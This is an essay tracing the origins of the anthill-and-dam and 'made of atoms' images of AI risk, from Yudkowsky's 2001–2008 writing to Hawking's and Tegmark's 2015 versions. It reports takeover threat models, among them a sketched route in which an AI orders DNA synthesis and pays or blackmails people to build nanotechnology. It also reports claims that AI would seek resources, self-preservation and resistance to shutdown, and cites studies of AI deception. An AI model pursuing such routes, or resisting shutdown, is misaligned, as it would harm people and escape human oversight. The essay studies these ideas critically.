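# Origins and public use of the anthill-and-dam image of AI risk

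## What the image says and what it was meant to correct

People use the anthill image to explain why advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might be dangerous. In this comparison, a sufficiently powerful AI would treat humanity roughly as human builders treat ants. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the most famous version in October 2015, while answering questions on Reddit. If you run a green hydroelectric project, Hawking wrote, and "there's an anthill in the region to be flooded, too bad for the ants." You have nothing against ants, but the valley must fill before the turbines can turn, and nobody redesigns a dam to save a nest. Tegmark (2015) reprinted the exchange in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI.

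The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and Elon Musk have both made nearly the same point. Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that an AI neither hates nor loves you, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else. In Musk's version, which appears in Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'*, the anthill is in the path of a new road.

In all three, a powerful party pursues a goal without ill will toward a weaker party and without considering its interests. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named each of these parts in *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, a Scientific American interview from the same month as Hawking's answer. Tegmark's dam builder has more power than the ants and goals that don't match theirs, but does not hate them.

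The ants die because the builder has power over them and does not care about them. Ants' goals conflict with ours too, but ants cannot flood our houses. A builder who cared about the ants would move the nest. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a LessWrong essay from January 2026, mainly emphasizes power, arguing that human preferences would stop mattering because people could no longer enforce them. The story leaves out hatred, which would also kill the ants, to show that they can die without it.

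The versions differ on why the weaker party dies. The dam builder gains nothing by flooding the nest, so the ants suffer by-product harm, which follows from a plan without serving it. Yudkowsky's sentence describes resource harm, which an agent does because it wants what the victim consists of or lives on. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) reproduces a later wording in which Yudkowsky makes this explicit by saying that leaving you alive is an opportunity cost to an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. An opportunity cost is what an agent gives up by leaving something unused. An ant colony on the next hill is safe from the reservoir, but distance offers little protection from an agent that can use matter of any kind. Hawking's example by itself therefore supports a milder warning than Yudkowsky's sentence.

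### The robot that turns evil

All of these were replies to an older story, in which people build thinking machines and the machines rise against them. The word "robot" comes from one such story, Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), whose artificial workers rebel and destroy their masters. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a report from the Royal Society (Britain's science academy) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, traces this plot from *R.U.R.* to the *Terminator* films and the television series *Westworld*. The story also suits film for practical reasons, since filmmakers need bodies to show and human actors are good at portraying human feelings.

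So films make the machines angry. In *The Terminator*, the computer system Skynet sends armed robots to hunt people down. In *The Matrix*, the machines resent people even though they have a use for them, farming their bodies for electricity. Yudkowsky points to the scene in which Agent Smith, an AI with a blank face and a level voice, shows his disgust with humanity while interrogating a prisoner.

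Yudkowsky blames anthropomorphism, the habit of expecting humanlike traits in things that are not human, and cites an experiment by Barrett and Keil (1996) on how stubborn the habit is. Subjects who said that God could be in many places at once still retold stories about God as if God were in one place, doing one task at a time. Another group made the same mistake, though significantly less, with matching stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors over every square centimetre of the earth. If that result is a guide, people who are told that an AI is not a person will still picture one, and they may need a different picture. The anthill image supplies one, although, oddly, it still represents the AI as a human being, one preoccupied with the dam.

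The film picture was common when Hawking wrote. He gave the dam example in reply to a teacher whose classes on AI kept ending in what the teacher called "The Terminator Conversation". In a 2016 CBS News survey, cited in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Seeing a film doesn't mean believing it, but *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018), a review of research on how people use computers, quotes a study in which most participants answered a question about the term AI by describing science fiction films. Their answers mentioned Skynet and HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

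Press coverage was more mixed. Articles about the danger typically carried a picture of an evil-looking robot with a weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. Even CNN's *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA* (2015), which reported the correction itself, reduced the teacher's question to whether Hawking believed in a "Skynet-like evil". Yet *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* also cites an analysis of *The New York Times* and associated content that found coverage of AI consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. The films probably did more to shape how people pictured an AI disaster than to persuade them that one was coming. That picture was not universal. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, the friendly robot cat of Japanese fiction.

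The Future of Life Institute's page identifies three mistakes in how films portray AI risk: that the danger depends on machines becoming conscious, becoming evil, or having robot bodies. Consciousness doesn't matter because a driverless car that hits you does the same damage whether or not it feels anything. Bodies are unnecessary because an AI with an internet connection could pay or manipulate people to act for it. The page uses the dam example only against the idea of evil. The example would do little to correct the other two mistakes because the dam's builder is a conscious human with earth-moving machinery. A reader who learned about AI risk from this example alone could still believe that an AI must be conscious and have a robot body to be dangerous.

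By January 2016 the correction had become a heading in a report for policymakers, *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*. In it, Amnon Eden (2016) wrote that the risks of AI "arise from indifference, not malevolence", and gave the example of an anthill under a new motorway. Eden complained that critics kept attacking the plots of films instead of researchers' arguments. The complaint is fair, but discrediting the film plots does not establish the anthill scenario, and a sceptic can reject both. Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* treats AI takeover in general as a misunderstanding of the technology and a distraction from more mundane and far more likely risks.

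### The terms of the argument

Superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify, because it beats people only at arithmetic. Definitions vary. Writing in Asia Times, a scientist who signed an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence describes it as systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets a higher bar, defining it as a system more capable than large organisations of people. The higher bar suits the dam example rather well, since no single person builds a dam. Genewein and colleagues also warn against assuming that such a system would be omnipotent, or that it could reshape matter at will with tiny robots. That caution applies more to Yudkowsky's sentence than to Hawking's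 example, because flooding a valley takes only ordinary engineering.

In this debate, something can have a goal without feeling anything. The Future of Life Institute gives the example of a heat-seeking missile. The simplest way to explain its flight is to say that it has the goal of hitting its target, and a goal in this sense is enough to make it dangerous.

An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from what the people it affects want. A navigation app that sends lorries down a village lane to save their drivers four minutes is misaligned with the villagers but aligned with the drivers, so it matters whose wishes count. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment relative to a party and concentrates on the developer, so that a misaligned system is one that pursues objectives its developer did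 not intend. Hawking's dam builder could count as aligned under that definition, because the builder may be doing exactly what the power company ordered and be misaligned only with the ants.

Indifference means giving another party's welfare no weight, for or against, when choosing what to do. Someone mowing a lawn is usually indifferent to the beetles in it. A child who pours boiling water on an insect nest for fun is malicious, because the child counts the insects' suffering as a benefit. A gardener who checks a hedge for birds' nests before trimming it counts the birds' welfare as a reason to wait.

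Malice and indifference can do equal harm, but they call for different precautions. A malicious agent will go out of its way to hurt you, even at some sacrifice to its other goals, so you would try not to provoke it or try to keep it from coming to hate you in the first place. An indifferent agent won't seek you out, so you are safer if you aren't in its way. But good behaviour won't protect you if you are (the ants had provoked nobody). You would be better protected by getting your welfare into its goals, or by keeping it from gaining the power to override you.

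Indifference is also compatible with killing on purpose. Eden gives the example of hunters who drove the sea mink to extinction. They meant to kill each mink they caught, but none of them sought to exterminate the species. The absence of malice towards a group is therefore less reassuring than it sounds.

An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps with almost any other aim. Money is a familiar example, since a student with no idea what to do after graduation can still be confident that savings will help. Electricity is another, so the dam serves an instrumental goal. Uuk and colleagues set out the theoretical claim that any AI system that pursues its goals persistently enough will probably gather resources, protect its own existence and resist attempts to stop it, because doing so helps with nearly every objective. Hawking made a similar prediction elsewhere in the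 Reddit session, crediting Steve Omohundro, and noted that this could cause problems for the people whose resources the AI took. If the claim holds, even a harmless-sounding goal could bring an AI into conflict with people, provided that the AI could pursue it better with more land, energy or materials.

### What could count as evidence

The anthill-and-dam comparison involves separate claims about who made it, how powerful agents behave, builders and ants, and its effect on listeners. The comparison itself is neither true nor false, but different evidence is relevant to each of these claims.

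- Dated documents can show who used the image, when and in what words, but they cannot show that the speaker was right, and a gap in the record does not prove that nobody said it earlier.
- Formal argument can show what follows from stated assumptions about an agent's goals and powers, but it cannot show that any real AI fits the assumptions.
- Real construction projects can show whether builders do in fact shrug at the animals in their way, but they cannot show that an AI would resemble a builder.
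- The conduct of AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, can show whether existing AI disregards people's wishes in pursuit of a goal, but it cannot settle what a far more capable system would do.
- Surveys and experiments can show what audiences believe and whether the image changes their minds, but they cannot show whether the new belief is correct.

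Evidence from AI agents is the most direct of these and also the easiest to read too much into, whether it is alarming or reassuring. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They checked whether each study measured what it set out to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its result would hold outside the test. None of the 19 did well on whether the result would hold outside the test. An AI that schemes in an artificial set-up may only be following a pattern that the prompt suggested. Reassuring results have the same weakness, because a system that behaves well in a test may behave differently in use. The review covers models up to mid-2025, which Uuk and colleagues say are a generation behind the frontier. They argue that the review does not refute the theoretical argument, since the behaviour may appear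 only in more capable systems.

That last point protects the theory from premature refutation, but it also means that a clean record in today's systems could never count for much against it. A poll of specialists wouldn't settle the question either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts disagree about how likely AI systems are to come to operate outside anyone's control, and about how severe the results would be.

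## The sentence about atoms, from 2001 to 2008

The atoms sentence first appears in a dated text in August 2006, but the ideas in its two halves are older. By mid-2001, Yudkowsky had argued with others about whether AIs might become indifferent to humanity, and had written about an AI that turns the Solar System into computers.

### Friendliness as number 5,347

Yudkowsky was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He was working on what he called Friendly AI, which would benefit people and not harm them, however capable it became. He tried out his ideas on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence and its consequences. There he argued with Ben Goertzel, the chief technology officer of an AI company called Webmind, among others. In a message from October 2000, Yudkowsky wrote that Goertzel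 seemed to picture an AI that grew more intelligent slowly and still operated within a human economy, while he himself expected a very rapid rise. He hoped at least to persuade Goertzel that it made sense to design for one.

Goertzel (2001) posted part of a later exchange on the blog *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather* on 28 January 2001. His first message granted Yudkowsky that AIs would probably lack our strong inclinations toward aggression and jealousy, because they would not have evolved among predators or had to fight for mates, and they could inspect their own minds and remove whatever they objected to. Goertzel doubted that this would keep them friendly. Even if their makers programmed the first AIs to be warm toward people, indifference might be an "inexorable attractor", a state that a system ends up in more or less wherever it starts. He based this on his experiments with genetic algorithms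 (programs that copy, vary and select candidate solutions over many generations), in which starting conditions had made little difference. If more starting points led to indifference than to warmth, random variation would carry AIs to indifference before long.

Yudkowsky asked what forces would create the attractor. He guessed that Goertzel was imagining AIs that killed and devoured one another, so that any AI that spent energy on being Friendly died out. But evolution needs imperfect replication, and Yudkowsky saw no clear reason for a Friendly AI to copy itself at all, or to let its copies become less Friendly if it did. He argued that an AI that could foresee its copies becoming less Friendly would treat copying itself as an unfriendly act.

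The famous number 5,347 comes from Goertzel's reply, in which he wrote that he was not thinking of a fight. He argued that most AIs would find other AIs more interesting than people, just as most people find other people more interesting than animals or computers. Imperfect copies could arise innocently, because an AI unsure whether a change would make it smarter might try it on a clone first. These AIs would want as many resources as they could get for their own goals, and "friendliness to humans" might end up as "number 5,347 on their priority list". Retellings can suggest that the item on the list is humans themselves, rather than friendliness to them. Goertzel wrote that people would just become less and less relevant, without the AIs developing a goal of killing them. He agreed that the first AIs able to copy themselves would probably want Friendly offspring, but he doubted that this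 would still be true of the 99th generation. The blog entry ends there, without a further answer from Yudkowsky.

Goertzel called much of this a guess, and the genetic algorithms are weak support for it because Yudkowsky's Friendly AI would try to keep its descendants like itself, which the candidate solutions in a genetic algorithm do not do. Goertzel also imagined a gentler future than the one in the atoms sentence. When a correspondent told him a few days earlier that he was really talking about the end of the human race, he replied that the arrival of humans had not been the end of nonhuman primates. His reply compared species, as the anthill image does, but he meant it to reassure.

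A low priority on the list is safe only if no higher one conflicts with it. That seems unlikely with 5,346 other priorities and a hunger for resources. Goertzel mentioned the hunger in the same sentence as the number, but he meant computing resources and discussed how AIs would compete with each other for them. He did not suggest that the AIs might want the atoms people are made of.

### The machine that settles the Riemann hypothesis

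Yudkowsky took up the reuse of matter a few months later in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a nearly book-length work that he launched on 15 June after circulating drafts for comment. Goertzel supplied a blurb calling it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. In the abstract, Yudkowsky asks whether a future AI's actions will be "safe or uncaring". By contrasting "uncaring" with "safe", he already treats indifference as a danger in itself.

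The opening chapters describe two AIs with power over a whole solar system. One is a benign superintelligence that acts as a perfectly Friendly "operating system" for all the matter there. The other is told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. It converts the entire Solar System into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process.

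This second AI would use the Earth's matter without a grudge against anyone, because more computers would help with the problem, building them takes matter, and its instructions don't require it to leave the Earth alone. The request is about as innocent as possible, since nobody asked for money, power or even a physical object. That makes the example stronger than Hawking's dam, where it is obvious from the start that the project will flood land.

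Yudkowsky attributed the story to a sceptic trying to discredit a one-paragraph definition of Friendliness; he was not predicting that it would happen. He called it a Devil's Contract scenario, after the tales in which the devil grants a wish to the letter and ruins the person who made it. He answered that the story persuades an audience only because everyone, including the sceptic, knows that the outcome would be unfriendly. People make that judgement with complicated mental equipment, he argued, and if programmers could build an AI that fully understood that equipment, they might not have to compromise on the design.

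That answer is hopeful, but it leaves the danger in place for any AI without the equipment. It also doesn't address the possibility that an AI might understand exactly what people would call unfriendly but have no goal that gave it a reason to care.

People often credit the Riemann story to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Yudkowsky's passage does not name Minsky, and no text by Minsky that contains the story has turned up. The credit could be right, because such ideas spread in conversation, but for now it is hearsay. The story resembles the atoms sentence in that an AI kills people because it has another use for matter, but no document shows that Yudkowsky had the story in mind when he wrote the later sentence.

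Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis in November 2026 with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The Solar System's survival does not test the thought experiment, which is about an AI that wants the answer above everything else and can take planets apart to get it. Alpöge guided the approach, and Claude had no means of turning the Earth into hardware.

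The proof makes the example look dated, because an AI has little reason to convert a planet into computers for a problem that turned out to need far fewer. But an AI that wanted to be as certain as possible of the answer could keep building machines to recheck the proof, so the story does not strictly depend on the problem being hard.

### Smiley faces on the mailing list

By 2006 Yudkowsky wanted people to stop reading *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). On 4 June he sent SL4 and several other lists a message headed *Two draft papers* (2006), offering drafts of two chapters for a volume on global catastrophic risks that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was editing. One was about cognitive biases. He intended the other, then called "Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk", to be the new standard introduction to Friendly AI, and asked people to redirect their links from *Creating Friendly AI* to it.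 Later that month he wrote that he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in the older work he would still call correct, but that some of its criticisms of other methods held up.

The economist Robin Hanson read both drafts, and called the chapter on biases excellent but was more critical of the one on AI (Hanson 2006). Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had a more personal complaint, because the AI chapter used his proposal as an example of failure. In 2001 Hibbard had suggested building machines that recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and value it for its own sake. In the chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence with this design would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Yudkowsky replied to Hibbard on 6 June that other AI researchers had made similar mistakes, and that he had singled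 out Hibbard because Hibbard had published his.

The smiley-face scenario is the Riemann story with a different product, and the dispute was over whether such an AI could exist. Hibbard (2006) thought the scenario contradicted itself because it required a system intelligent enough to rule the world but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human being.

Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is different from classifying them the way people want. Suppose an AI learns from three human smiles, labelled as good, and from a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars, labelled as bad. If it later comes across a smiley face, it can easily tell the drawing apart from a human smile. But the training examples fit both a rule that counts only human smiles as good and a rule that also counts smiley faces. Neither the new picture nor more computing power would show the AI which rule the programmers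 meant.

Hibbard answered that people agree almost unanimously on what counts as human, so a sufficiently intelligent AI would learn to classify things as people do if its reward depended on it. Yudkowsky had already imagined how a reward for human agreement might go wrong, with tiny molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" in place of people who mean it. Hibbard had the stronger argument about stupidity, since a very capable AI would surely know a speaker from a person. But Yudkowsky was worried about what the AI would try to get, and Hibbard's appeal to intelligence does not settle that. Neither persuaded the other, but Yudkowsky promised a footnote pointing readers to Hibbard's rebuttal, and the next draft has one.

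### Where the sentence stands

That next draft is dated 31 August 2006, as is the institute's Korean translation, and contains the earliest known use of the atoms sentence by Yudkowsky or anyone else. The June draft may have had it too. Messages from that month show that the draft already criticised Hibbard, but not whether it included the sentence.

By August the chapter had its final title, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". Yudkowsky explained that he had not called it "Global Risks of Artificial Intelligence" because AI might also be a powerful solution to the other risks in the book. He thanked Goertzel, Hanson and Hibbard, among others, for their comments.

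An earlier section of the draft has a sentence similar to the one about atoms. Natural selection, Yudkowsky wrote, "isn't friendly, nor does it hate you, nor will it leave you alone". Many biologists before the 1960s had expected evolution to produce results that people would find nice, and had thought up elaborate reasons why it would, but they were disappointed. Natural selection is a better-founded example than the Riemann story because it is real and has destroyed countless living things without any attitude toward them. An AI, which people design, would not necessarily be as indifferent to living things, and Yudkowsky wrote the chapter to get people to build one that was not.

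Oxford University Press published the chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic edited. The atoms sentence is on page 333, in the section "Threats and promises", where it ends an argument that a hostile-looking outcome would not require a war.

Yudkowsky starts by calculating that physics would allow a mind to run a million times as fast as a human brain, doing a year of thinking every 31 seconds. Such a mind would have good reason to replace slow human hands with something faster, and the obvious candidate is molecular nanotechnology, or machines that build things out of individual atoms and molecules. Yudkowsky sketches one way to get it. The AI works out how proteins fold, then emails DNA sequences to laboratories that synthesise them to order. It gets somebody to mix the vials that arrive by paying, blackmailing or fooling them. The proteins form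 a very primitive machine, which builds a better machine, and so on. He imagines that this might take about a week, but admits that the whole scenario is only something he thought of.

An AI with such tools, Yudkowsky writes, does not need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure, because it can rearrange all the matter in the Solar System to suit its goal. This is fatal for us unless the AI specifically considers how the rearrangement affects existing patterns "such as biology and people". The atoms sentence then gives the reason: in the book's version, the AI "neither hates you, nor loves you", but it can put the atoms in your body to some other use. In the next sentence Yudkowsky returns to speed, saying that by the time you have finished thinking that you should do something, you have already lost.

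The sentence holds only if the AI can rebuild matter more or less at will and its goals give no weight to what happens to people, though it states neither condition. The following paragraph describes an AI with the same tools and better goals, which might eliminate disease. Denying that the AI loves you is therefore as important as denying that it hates you, since readers who have stopped expecting a robot army may still expect a kindly machine.

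Earlier in the August draft, Yudkowsky described what he called the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, in which someone reasons that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of them. This skips the question of whether the AI would want to bake them. One of his own examples of the fallacy is the argument that we should not build AI because a sufficiently powerful one could wipe out humanity. The atoms sentence is meant to supply the missing motive, but does so only partly. It tells us that the AI *can* use your atoms, and the reason to think it would comes from the paragraph before. On its own, the sentence comes uncomfortably close to the fallacy he described.

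"Threats and promises" mentions other small animals but no ants. Yudkowsky observes that storytellers like an enemy who is not strong enough to squash the heroes like bugs, and that Goliath against a fruit fly would make a poor story. He also sorts the usual metaphors for a smarter-than-human AI into three families, all of which he calls unreliable. People compare the AI to a human genius, to a civilisation from the future, or to another species, as when a wolf faces a hunter and cannot understand how a gun works. He thinks the comparison between species is the closest but does not lend itself to detailed stories, though Hawking later told one about a dam.

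### The wording people remember

The sentence changed a little between the draft and the book, and again as people repeated it. *But why would the AI kill us*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains a typical later version. The paperclip wording that Caplan reproduced in 2016, however, is Yudkowsky's own.

| Version | Hate and love | The atoms | Their use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, August 2006 | "does not hate you, nor does it love you" | "made out of atoms" | "which it can use for something else" |
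| Oxford volume, 2008 | "neither hates you, nor loves you" | "made out of atoms" | "that it can use for something else" |
| Yudkowsky's rewording, in Caplan | "doesn't hate you" | "made out of atoms" | "that it can use to make paperclips" |
| *But why would the AI kill us* | "does not hate you, nor does it love you" | "made of atoms" | "which it can use for something else" |

The change from draft to book looks like copy-editing. The book also replaces "which" with "that" in other sentences and spells out the draft's contractions, and the meaning of the atoms sentence stays the same. The forum post follows the draft, apart from the missing "out". One likely reason is that the draft is easier to get than the book. Yudkowsky offers the draft as a free download on his website and lets anyone copy it if they credit him and leave the text unaltered.

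Changing "made out of" to "made of" doesn't affect the meaning, but people also shorten the ending to say only that you are made of atoms the AI can use. This omits "for something else", which makes clear that the AI is after some other product and that your atoms are merely a convenient supply. Without those words, the AI might seem to want human bodies in particular, like the machines in *The Matrix*. The 2016 rewording avoids this by naming the product, but it leaves out that the AI does not love you, and so no longer warns anyone who hopes that the AI will be kind.

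Quoting the sentence outside the chapter changes its meaning more than any of these edits. On page 333, "the AI" means the unfriendly AI with nanotechnology that Yudkowsky has just described. Quoted alone, the sentence seems to be about AI in general. Yudkowsky had cautioned against such general claims, writing near the start of the chapter that any two AI designs might be less alike than you and a petunia.

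## The anthill and the dam in 2015

Hawking's image of the anthill reached a much larger audience than Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms, which was published in an academic volume. Hawking used the image on the discussion site Reddit, in an Ask Me Anything session, where well-known guests take questions from the public.

Reddit, the magazine WIRED and the phone company Nokia opened Hawking's session on 27 July 2015, and users had until 4 August to send in questions (The Christian Science Monitor, *Got a question for Stephen Hawking?*). The session was unusually slow because Hawking was almost completely paralysed and wrote by picking words from a computer screen, so the moderators of Reddit's science forum split it into two parts. Users would vote on the questions, Hawking would choose the ones he felt able to answer, and the moderators would paste in his replies later (Darrow, 2015, *Here's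 your chance to ask super-genius Stephen Hawking (almost) anything*).

Hawking spent weeks of his spare time on the replies, according to the news agency UPI. They appeared on 8 October, the archive date on the moderators' introduction, which was republished as *Science AMA Series* (2023) by Hawking and r/Science AMAs. He answered nine questions, six of them about AI.

### What the teacher asked

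The teacher who prompted the dam example taught AI, machine learning and robotics, and told students that the media exaggerated the dangers of AI. The teacher said the real danger was that AI, like any complicated code that nobody fully understands, might behave unpredictably in unusual cases. The teacher thought this differed from what most people meant by dangerous AI, because the software had no motives, feelings or evil morals and was "merely (ruthlessly)" optimising a function that people had written themselves.

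The teacher added that the media often presented Hawking and Musk as believers in evil AI, although the letter they had signed did not express that belief. (The Future of Life Institute had drafted the letter, which called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial".) Students who knew of the reports would object to the teacher's view, and an enjoyable argument followed. The teacher asked how Hawking would describe his own beliefs to the class, whether his views and the teacher's could be reconciled, whether it was naive to dismiss the Terminator kind of AI, and what morals to teach students interested in the field.

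Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresent what people say. He wrote, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." A superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, so people would be in trouble if those goals weren't aligned with human ones. He then gave the anthill example and urged against putting humanity in the ants' position. He ended by asking the teacher to get students thinking about how to ensure that AI is beneficial, as well as how to create it.

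Hawking never said outright whether the two views were compatible, and they are less alike than his friendly tone suggests. The teacher was worried about software failing in a case its programmers hadn't foreseen, whereas Hawking's dam works as intended. More testing might catch the teacher's kind of fault, but it wouldn't save the ants, because the builders plan to flood the valley.

The teacher's remark about ruthless optimisation is closer to Hawking's point, and it includes the fact that people write the function, which the dam example lacks. Unlike the ants, who had no say in the builder's goals, people can at least try to choose what an AI will aim at. That puts us in a better position, provided that those choosing know how to specify what they want.

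### Snails and resources

In the dam example, Hawking assumes that the AI will be far more powerful than we are and that its project will need the place where we live. He gave reasons for both assumptions in other answers.

One user doubted that a creature could make something more intelligent than itself, and asked where people should draw the line if it could. Hawking replied that we are smarter than our ape-like ancestors and Einstein was smarter than his parents. He drew the line where an AI becomes better than people at designing AI. It could then improve itself repeatedly without human help, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" might produce machines whose intelligence exceeds ours "by more than ours exceeds that of snails".

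Hawking's two precedents show that descendants can be more intelligent than their ancestors, but they are weak evidence about how far or how fast. Evolution took millions of years to get from apes to humans, and the gap between Einstein and his parents was much smaller than the gap between a person and a snail. The argument therefore depends mostly on self-improvement. Hawking also uses the snails only to show the size of the gap and doesn't describe anything happening to them.

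The reason an AI might need our land came up when a biologist challenged Hawking. The biologist wrote that species compete for resources because billions of years of selection have favoured the ones that reproduce most. An AI has no such history and might not care about reproducing, so the biologist asked why we should assume that it would be a threat, and one that outweighed the benefits of creating "a sort of benevolent God".

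Hawking accepted much of this. He wrote that people should resist the temptation to expect an AI to have the kind of goals that evolution produces, because a designed AI could in principle have any goals. But he expected an extremely intelligent AI to seek survival and resources as a means to its other goals, a view he credited to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro.

Hawking gave the same answer, almost word for word, to a user who asked whether an AI would have a will to survive. Darrow reported that somebody had asked on the opening day whether AI should include self-preservation code. If Hawking and Omohundro are right, leaving that code out might not make much difference.

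Hawking's answer about resources is closer to Yudkowsky's argument than the dam example is, because it describes harm from losing resources. Hawking still claimed much less than Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms does, because people can survive losing their resources.

Hawking also warned about harm from the people who own the machines. Asked about unemployment, he wrote that most people could end up miserably poor if these owners successfully lobbied against sharing the wealth. When a recent graduate asked whether his warnings were about current AI or the distant future, he said the distant future, and advised against trusting anyone who claimed to know whether human-level AI would arrive in the graduate's lifetime. But learning how to make AI beneficial might take decades, so he wanted researchers to start at once "rather than the night before the first strong AI is switched on".

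### The same dam in Scientific American

In Tegmark's version, the builder finds the anthill just before turning on the water. Tegmark told the story to David Pogue, a technology journalist whose column in the October 2015 issue of Scientific American, *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?*, was about Tegmark and his institute. The story appears in a separate set of excerpts from the conversation, also in Scientific American, and not in the column. Tegmark's example in the column is a super-intelligent car that you tell to reach the airport as fast as possible, and that delivers you "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit".

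Tegmark first asks Pogue whether he would stomp on an ant on the pavement for fun. When Pogue says no, Tegmark hypothetically puts him in charge of the dam. The rest closely matches Hawking's answer.

| Element | Tegmark, to Pogue | Hawking, on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Stepping on an ant | "would you actively go and stomp on it just for kicks?" | "steps on ants out of malice" |
| The project | "in charge of this big hydroelectric plant that's gonna bring green energy" | "in charge of a hydroelectric green energy project" |
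| The nest | "an anthill right in the middle of the flood zone" | "an anthill in the region to be flooded" |
| The verdict | "It's too bad for the ants, right?" | "too bad for the ants" |
| No ill will | "It's not that you're an evil ant-killer" | "You're probably not an evil ant-hater" |
| Goals | "your goals weren't aligned with the goals of the ants" | "if those goals aren't aligned with ours, we're in trouble" |
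| Power | "you were more powerful than the ants" | "extremely good at accomplishing its goals" |
| Closing wish | "so that we don't end up being those ants" | "Let's not place humanity in the position of those ants" |

Tegmark's and Hawking's versions differ most in their order. Tegmark tells the story first and then explains it, so his remarks about goals and power describe the builder and the ants, and he brings in AI only at the end. Hawking begins with the AI's competence and goals, then uses the ants as an illustration. Quoting only Hawking's sentence about the anthill therefore leaves out his explanation, which is in the two sentences before it.

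Hawking's version also refers to competence instead of power. An agent that is good enough at achieving its goals will usually gain power over others. But "more powerful than the ants" directly explains why the ants can't stop the dam, while Hawking leaves the reader to infer the reason.

Tegmark's builder knows about the nest and floods it anyway. Hawking doesn't say whether his builder knows, and many real builders presumably never notice the nests they destroy. The difference matters to anyone hoping to be spared, because pointing out the nest might help with a builder who hadn't noticed it but wouldn't stop Tegmark's.

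Tegmark then described King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that this included his food and his daughter. Tegmark said that machines that obey us will do literally what we tell them. The Midas story fills the gap that the teacher's question exposed in the dam example, because Midas chose the goal himself and still suffered.

### Who thought of it

The dates slightly favour Tegmark. A blog reproduces Pogue's column, *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* (2015), with the date 22 September, more than two weeks before Hawking's answers came out. If the excerpts come from the conversation Pogue had for the column, as he implies, Tegmark had told the story by then. The excerpts are dated only by the October issue, so they may have appeared before or after Hawking's answers.

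Hawking, however, could have written his answer at any time after 27 July. He had certainly finished it before 8 October, because The Independent's *Stephen Hawking says 'women are the most intriguing mystery' in Reddit AMA* included it among answers that the newspaper had obtained early. Pogue finished his column after July, since he refers to an open letter on autonomous weapons that Tegmark's institute released that month, but he may have talked to Tegmark earlier. Hawking could therefore have written about the anthill before, during or after the week when Tegmark described it to Pogue.

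The two versions are too similar to be a coincidence. A story about killing ants without malice needs a nest and somebody with a reason to destroy it, but it doesn't need a dam, let alone a green one. Two people might both think of a dam, but they are much less likely also to put "you" in charge of it, contrast it with stepping on an ant, and use the words "too bad for the ants" and "those ants". One man probably got the example from the other, or both got it from somewhere else. The similarity doesn't show which, because it would be just as close whoever had borrowed the example.

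Hawking and Tegmark had plenty of opportunities to share the image. By May 2015, Hawking was on the scientific advisory board of Tegmark's institute. That month, in *Hawking AI speech*, Tegmark (2015) praised a talk on AI that Hawking had just given at a Google conference outside London. The two had also published a warning about AI in 2014 with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Frank Wilczek. The blog post *We should take Skynet seriously* quotes part of the warning, in which the four describe AI as "potentially the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity".

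Hawking used nearly the same words in his Reddit reply to the graduate, writing that human-level AI was "likely to be either the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity". They also appear just before the dam example in his posthumous book, in a passage reprinted in the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018). So Hawking reused wording from a text he had written with Tegmark, and he could have picked up the dam example the same way. But he was one of the text's four authors, so the phrase may have been his originally.

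Neither man credited anyone for the dam. Hawking did credit Omohundro in the same session, which might suggest that he thought of the dam as his own, but people are often more careful about crediting arguments than illustrations. When Tegmark reposted Hawking's answers on 12 October, he didn't mention that he had been telling the same story. Perhaps he hadn't come up with it, or perhaps he saw no reason to detract from a famous supporter's success.

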